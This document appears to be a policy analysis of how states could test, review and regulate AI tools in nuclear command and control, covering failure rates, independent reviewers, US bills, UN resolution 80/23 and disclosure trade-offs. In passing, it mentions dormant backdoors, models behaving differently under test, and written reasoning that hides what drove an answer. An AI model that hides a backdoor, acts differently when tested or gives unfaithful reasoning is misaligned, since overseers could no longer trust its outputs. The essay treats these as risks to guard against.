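Classifiers are the easiest of the four kinds of tool to examine. A state can use recordings to test a filter that removes ordinary clutter, run it alongside the existing system for a year, and prove some properties of the software around it. The inputs to a simple image classifier also contain few signs of a test that could change its behavior, although a hidden backdoor could still stay dormant. This evidence could support a claimed failure rate of about 1 in 1,000 for familiar events. It could not support a similar claim for a nuclear attack, so the filter should never be able to suppress a reading on its own.

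Examiners can check whether a fusion system matches the right satellite detection to the right radar track, and they can disconnect one sensor at a time to see how the result changes. They can't verify the probability of an attack that the system displays, because it depends on a prior that nobody can test. A useful approval would cover the combined track but not the probability.

Examiners have to judge a language model separately for each task. To test a summariser, they could take 300 sets of old intelligence reports and have analysts check each summary for invented or missing facts. If the analysts found no serious errors, the upper limit on the rate of serious errors would be 1%, which might be acceptable for a tool whose readers open the original reports before relying on it. When a model recommends whether to use nuclear weapons or assesses a rival's intentions, examiners can find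 faults, such as an answer that changes with the wording of the question, but they have no way to show that the advice is reliable enough for a leader to depend on.

Agents are the hardest to examine because each step changes what happens next. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete a 20-step task without an error only about 82% of the time, if the errors are independent. It may also meet combinations of events that no tester tried. Examiners can do better by testing the limits on what the agent can access. Ordinary access-control software enforces those limits, and engineers can inspect it line by line under rules much like the Air Force's. On present evidence, these checks could justify giving an agent read-only access to a copy of a nuclear network's status data, but not permission to change the network.

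## Review and rules: who examines the tools and what they may refuse

A year of tests may show that a filter rejects fewer than one real launch in a hundred, but somebody still has to decide whether that is good enough. An official who ordered the filter, or who will miss a deadline without it, has a reason to approve it.

### What makes a review independent

Independent reviewers need access to classified designs, because a demonstration would not reveal whether satellite and radar reports pass through the same software. They also need enough skill to notice when 30,000 test cases are just 100 launches with noise added. Their budget and careers must not depend on the programme or its commander. Finally, they need the power to keep a tool out of service, since a programme under time pressure can ignore an advisory panel. The table applies these conditions to the possible reviewers in the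 United States.

| Reviewer | Access to designs | Technical skill | Freedom from the programme | Power to stop deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Strategic Command | Yes | Strong on operations, less clear on AI | No | Can decline to use a tool |
| Pentagon's operational test office | Yes | Yes, while it has the staff | Outside the programme, inside the Pentagon | Can report and delay |
| Congress and its auditors | Some members and staff | Limited | Yes | Yes, but slowly |
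| Outside experts with clearances | Whatever the government shows them | Yes | Mostly, though the government picks them | None |
| Companies that supply models | Their own model only | Strong on the model, weak on nuclear operations | No | Can refuse to supply |

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* would put US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in charge of assessing the risks. It would also give that office and the research agency DARPA a role on the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates the Pentagon's and the Department of Energy's work on nuclear weapons. These bodies have most of the necessary knowledge, but they also build, buy or use the tools. STRATCOM, for example, knows how a missile warning conference runs, but two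 successive commanders have told Congress that they want AI.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, is better placed. The office is separate from the programmes it tests and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. A Senate committee wants it to ensure that military AI also works against "adaptive adversaries". The administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A cut that large could leave the office with too few people to examine the tools, even if it remained legally independent.

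Congress can withhold money, and it has auditors at GAO, who criticised the warning system's computers in 1981. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* describes a recent requirement that the Air Force report every year on the cost and progress of its B-21 bomber, and that the head of GAO then tell Congress whether the report is good enough. Congress could require the same reports and reviews for decision aids, with error rates in place of costs. It can also protect other reviewers. A law passed in December 2025 bars the defence secretary from eliminating certain cyber red teams unless he first gives Congress a certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). But such laws may lag behind the tools, because Congress passes them about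 once a year and a developer can change a model every month.

Suppliers know their own models best, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. Suppliers also have an interest in making the sale. Their one real power is to refuse certain uses, and events in 2026 showed that refusing may achieve little. In a press release from Senator Chris Coons' office, *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), two Democratic senators accused the Pentagon of trying to blacklist AI companies that insisted on safeguards and prohibited mass surveillance. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the concerns of one such company, Anthropic, to the limits that the Senate committee proposed.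 By September the Pentagon was preparing to move its classified work off Anthropic's models.

If a company refuses to supply a model, the customer can get the same function from a competitor with fewer conditions. A state would also be foolish to let a company switch off a warning aid during a crisis. Suppliers are more useful when they report incidents that government testers might never learn of on their own. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in the US Senate in June, lists the kinds of incident that matter, including theft of a model's weights, tampering with its training data, discovery of a backdoor, and worrying behaviour that the supplier had not disclosed.

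No single reviewer in the table meets every condition, but a state could combine several. Congress could fund a panel of cleared outside specialists for several years at a time and give it the right to see the test office's data and the supplier's records. If the panel objected to a tool, the defence secretary could overrule it only in writing, with a copy to the defence committees. The decision would remain with an official who answers to the president, but nobody could quietly ignore the objection. The panel should be able to object to putting a tool into service, including after a major update, but duty officers would still have to decide whether to stop using it during an alert.

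### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is an independent, periodic examination of how nuclear systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The American model is a committee that Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up in 1990 under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. It examined whether the command system could prevent unauthorised use and still carry out a genuine order in time. The Navy later changed its missile submarines so that a crew needs a code from outside the boat before it can launch.

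In the defence authorisation act for 2022, Congress ordered a similar review of the nuclear weapons, the command and communications network, and the system that assesses missile warnings. It asked for ways to make digital technology more secure and to prevent nuclear use through accident, misinterpretation or miscalculation, among other causes. This wording is broad enough to include a warning aid that misleads a president but can't launch weapons itself. The Pentagon had to submit the review to the congressional defence committees, which can act on secret findings but can't use them to reassure the public or a rival.

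In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct new reviews that include AI. It argues that AI may have undermined three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can adequately test the technology. Unlike a new radar or radio, AI affects many systems at once, and commercial firms drive its development. The Initiative wants the reviews to cover intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting as well as nuclear command itself.

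This is a good reason to widen the reviews. If reviewers stopped at the official boundary of the nuclear command system, they would never see the summary that left out a rival's annual exercise. But a wider review takes longer and gives more people access to secrets, and reviewers could spend years listing every program that contributes to a nuclear briefing. They could instead start with a few finished products, such as a warning assessment and a list of strike options, and trace each one back to its sources.

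Keeping such a review up to date is harder. About thirty years passed between Cheney's committee and the review that Congress ordered. Fail-safe reviewers can judge how the state approves and withdraws tools, but someone else has to check each version of a tool.

### American law and the gap for decision aids

Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 set out a statement of policy that using AI must not compromise the principle that people take positive action to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. As the Federation of American Scientists quotes it, the principle covers carrying out a decision but not the advice behind it.

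The act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, deals with military AI more generally. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires a security policy for all the Pentagon's AI that addresses threats such as data poisoning. It also creates a team to write standards for the performance, testing and security of AI models. None of the AI provisions the Service singles out is specific to nuclear command, though the general rules should apply there too.

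Another provision creates a steering committee on the future of AI. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the committee has no dedicated staff or budget and only has to meet every three months before reporting to Congress by 31 January 2027. Such a committee might advise on strategy, but it could hardly examine a warning system.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 contains the Pentagon's main rules on autonomy in weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways explain that it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not tools that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. They attribute this omission to a mistaken belief that such tools preserve human judgement because a person still authorises the use of force. Guided weapons are therefore subject to stricter rules than software whose advice leads a commander to fire them.

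They propose extending the directive. A named person would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated targets or recommended lethal force, and operators would review every AI-generated target at each stage. Lawyers would examine the tools, and logs would preserve the model's readable reasoning. In nuclear command, the president is already accountable for the decision, so naming the person responsible for each assessment that reaches the president would be more useful. The logs would help investigators, but a model's written reasoning can omit what changed its answer.

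Congress was still considering further rules in late 2026. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act for fiscal 2027 that would prohibit AI from making any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". According to the Arms Control Association, the draft omits the ban on AI for nuclear targeting that Gillibrand had proposed. The draft largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

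Under the Coons–Reed bill, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering would review an AI system before development and again before it entered service. That official is also responsible for advancing military technology, so the review would not be fully independent. The bill exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from the reviews. A lawyer could argue that this exempts a nuclear decision aid, or that the aid falls under the bill's separate rules for AI capabilities. Congress could settle the question by naming decision aids in the text.

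Each approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". That might suit a drone with a new battery, but two versions of a language model can have similar specifications and give different advice. The bill requires testing after changes to ensure that safety features still work, but the exemption might remove this requirement for decision aids too.

Gillibrand's bill is more demanding. It treats AI that selects nuclear targets as "high-consequence", and its definition of the term also mentions nuclear command, control and communications. A very senior official would have to approve such a tool in writing, after realistic tests and a legal review, with records of its known limitations and ways of failing. The Pentagon would have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before first using a new category of tool, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary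 circumstances. It is unclear whether a warning filter would count automatically, because the bill's list of compulsory categories mentions only nuclear targeting and launch.

Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that the House of Representatives passed its version of the defence act on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, after Democrats had blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran. The House bill would create a programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate committee's draft would set up a similar record of failures and near misses, so this proposal may be more likely than most to remain in the final act after negotiations.

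In mid-November the ban on AI launch decisions was still only a proposal. Congress had yet to negotiate and pass a final text, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Defense Daily's *Kaine* quotes a senator on the armed services committee who expected the act and the Pentagon's funding to "get resolved at the same time". The bills lapse if Congress does not finish before its term ends in early January 2027.

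### Rules between states

On 1 December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. In its main request, quoted by Kimball, the Assembly asks nuclear states that have not yet done so to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control over these systems, which must not start decisions to use nuclear weapons on their own.

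The resolution is not legally binding, but to meet its language on "operationalizing," a government would have to explain what its staff do to stay in control, which goes further than most national promises. It could still comply with a vague page about trained personnel, because the passage Kimball quotes sets no standard for testing or review.

Other diplomacy has achieved less. In 2023 the United States drafted a declaration on responsible military AI that included human control over actions critical to nuclear decisions, but the published version left this out. Kimball also reports that talks under another General Assembly resolution, 80/58, were inconclusive. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was the third in a row to end without agreement.

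In a September editorial, the Arms Control Association urged Presidents Trump and Xi to use their summit that month to begin talks on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. After the summit, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI. The channel could help the two governments explain an accident, but neither would learn through it what software the other uses to assess a missile warning.

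### Bar, assess or hurry

Kimball wants to bar AI from some functions, such as selecting targets for nuclear war plans or revising them during a war. He calls for firebreaks, technical or procedural barriers that stop an AI output from leading to nuclear use or escalation without human approval. For example, AI that helps with early warning would have no physical connection to the systems that authorise a launch.

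This position does not depend on proving how rarely a model fails. Even an engineer who doesn't understand the model can confirm that no cable or radio link joins two systems. A firm ban is also harder to erode than a rule that permits "appropriate" use, because each small extension would be an obvious breach. But disconnecting the warning software from the launch system would not stop a false warning from reaching the president. The ban on target selection would restrict more of the advice itself, though somebody would have to decide whether it covers software that only updates a list of enemy bases.

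The Federation of American Scientists would instead assess each use separately. Its memo distinguishes early warning and decision support from modelling how warheads age, a largely internal task in which a mistake poses less operational risk. A single set of rules for "AI" would probably be too strict for warhead modelling and too lax for the other two. Lin offers six signs of a lower-risk use, and insists that they have no common scale. The table applies them to three invented tools.

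| Sign of lower risk | Filter for sunlit cloud, raw readings visible | Target list drawn up in peacetime | Options ranked during an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do little harm | Usually | No | No |
| Companies do similar work | Yes, in spotting fires | Partly | Hardly |
| People have time to review the output | Minutes | Months | Almost none |
| Somebody can check it against the truth | For known launches and fires | For locations, not for effects on a war | No |
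| Work can continue without it | Yes, if crews practise | Yes | Yes, with prepared plans |
| Somebody can limit the harm if it fails | Yes | Until launch | Only if the leader notices |

Lin considers AI less risky for choosing targets in advance than in real time, because people can check the advance choices. Kimball would bar both uses. Reviewing each use separately can distinguish these cases, but reviewers could also approve twenty tools that each look reasonable and together form a chain nobody has assessed. They would have to examine how each new tool connects to the others before approving it.

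Supporters of faster adoption argue that waiting carries risks. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a summary of the Coons–Reed bill, warns that China and Russia are accelerating their own military AI and that the United States risks losing a decisive advantage. The summary covers military AI in general and also calls for human oversight. For nuclear command, advocates can add that the present system reported false attacks in 1979 and 1980. If a filter really would halve the number of false alarms, the higher number would continue for as long as further study delayed it. Reviewers who demand perfection from the new tool but never examine the equipment it replaces could leave the state less safe.

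The comparison with present systems is fair, but it supports only tools that reviewers have shown to be better than those systems. The argument about rivals is weaker for nuclear warning than for conventional war, where a country with slower drones may lose a battle. If China adopted an unreliable warning tool, the United States would gain nothing by adopting one too. If China used AI to find American submarines, the United States might need quieter submarines more than faster advice for the president.

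### Facts that could settle part of the argument

These positions reflect different attitudes to risk, but they also depend on factual questions, such as whether AI tools make fewer or less dangerous mistakes than the people and software they would replace. Running the tools alongside existing systems could answer this for ordinary clutter but not for advice during a nuclear attack, which strengthens the case for banning that use.

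People also disagree about how often staff would catch a tool's mistakes. Lin tolerates target lists prepared in advance, assuming that planners use the months available to check them. The old database entry behind the Minab strike shows that an error can survive for years if checking it is nobody's job. A reviewer could plant wrong entries in a copy of a target list and count how many the planners find.

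To assess the argument about rivals, intelligence agencies would have to find out whether a rival is using AI in nuclear command itself or mainly in conventional operations, and whether the difference threatens anyone's ability to retaliate. They can't learn this from public speeches about an AI race, because American officials have given inconsistent accounts of their own progress, and a rival's officials may exaggerate too.

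Specialists also disagree about whether one state can check another's limits on AI. Lin thinks it is essentially impossible, even with highly intrusive inspections. An inspector cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is running, and a determined government could disguise the code's purpose. Kimball nevertheless prefers a binding agreement. Governments might still want an agreement they couldn't verify if it restrained their own militaries, but they would be unwise to give up anything essential in return.

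### Secrecy

Disclosure may reassure a rival that software will not start a war, or it may show the rival where to attack. Which effect is stronger depends on what the state reveals.

| What a state could disclose | How it might reassure a rival | What an attacker could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Which functions use no AI | Reduces fear of an automated launch | Which functions still use older equipment |
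| That staff see each sensor's report separately | Suggests that they can catch a software error | Which reports to falsify together |
| How long staff wait for confirmation | Shows that a launch will not be instant | How much time an attack would have |
| The tool's errors in tests | Shows how reliable it is | Which decoys might work |
| The code and training data | Allows a partial check | Almost everything needed to fool it |

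The most convincing evidence is therefore also the most dangerous to share. The first two items are much safer to share, though a rival has to take them largely on trust. The change to American submarines after Cheney's committee is a useful precedent, because the public knows that a crew needs an outside code but not what the code is.

Kimball proposes that nuclear states report regularly to a standing group of government experts on the AI tools in their command systems and the measures they take against the risks. Reports limited to these two subjects would reveal little that helps an attacker. They could also expose differences between states. For example, one government might count a language model that briefs commanders as part of nuclear command, while another might not. The experts could ask about such differences without seeing any code.

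Even short reports might reveal too much about a state with a small arsenal and only a few command posts. Such a state could describe its rules for approving tools but keep the list of tools secret. A rival would learn less, and other states could reasonably accept this if the alternative was no report.

The Arms Control Association also wants independent audits to make sure states follow good practice, but it does not explain who would conduct them. Foreign auditors would need to see the items in the last two rows of the table, and no nuclear state is likely to allow that. National auditors could see everything, but a rival would have little reason to believe them. Their audits would mainly protect the state from its own mistakes, which is still a good reason to carry them out.

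Cryptography could help slightly. An auditor could publish a hash of the approved software, a short string of characters calculated from the software but revealing nothing useful about how it works. Altered software would almost certainly produce a different string, so the auditor could later confirm that a copy matched the approved version. But a rival would have no proof that the state was running that copy in its command centre, so Lin's objection would still apply.

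Incident reports may be the easiest to exchange, because they can describe what happened without explaining the software. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. Nuclear states could extend that promise to AI. If a faulty tool caused bombers to start their engines, the government could tell its rival that the alert was false and had ended. It would not have to say which sensor had failed. The rival would still learn that something could fool the system, and some military officers would object to revealing even that.
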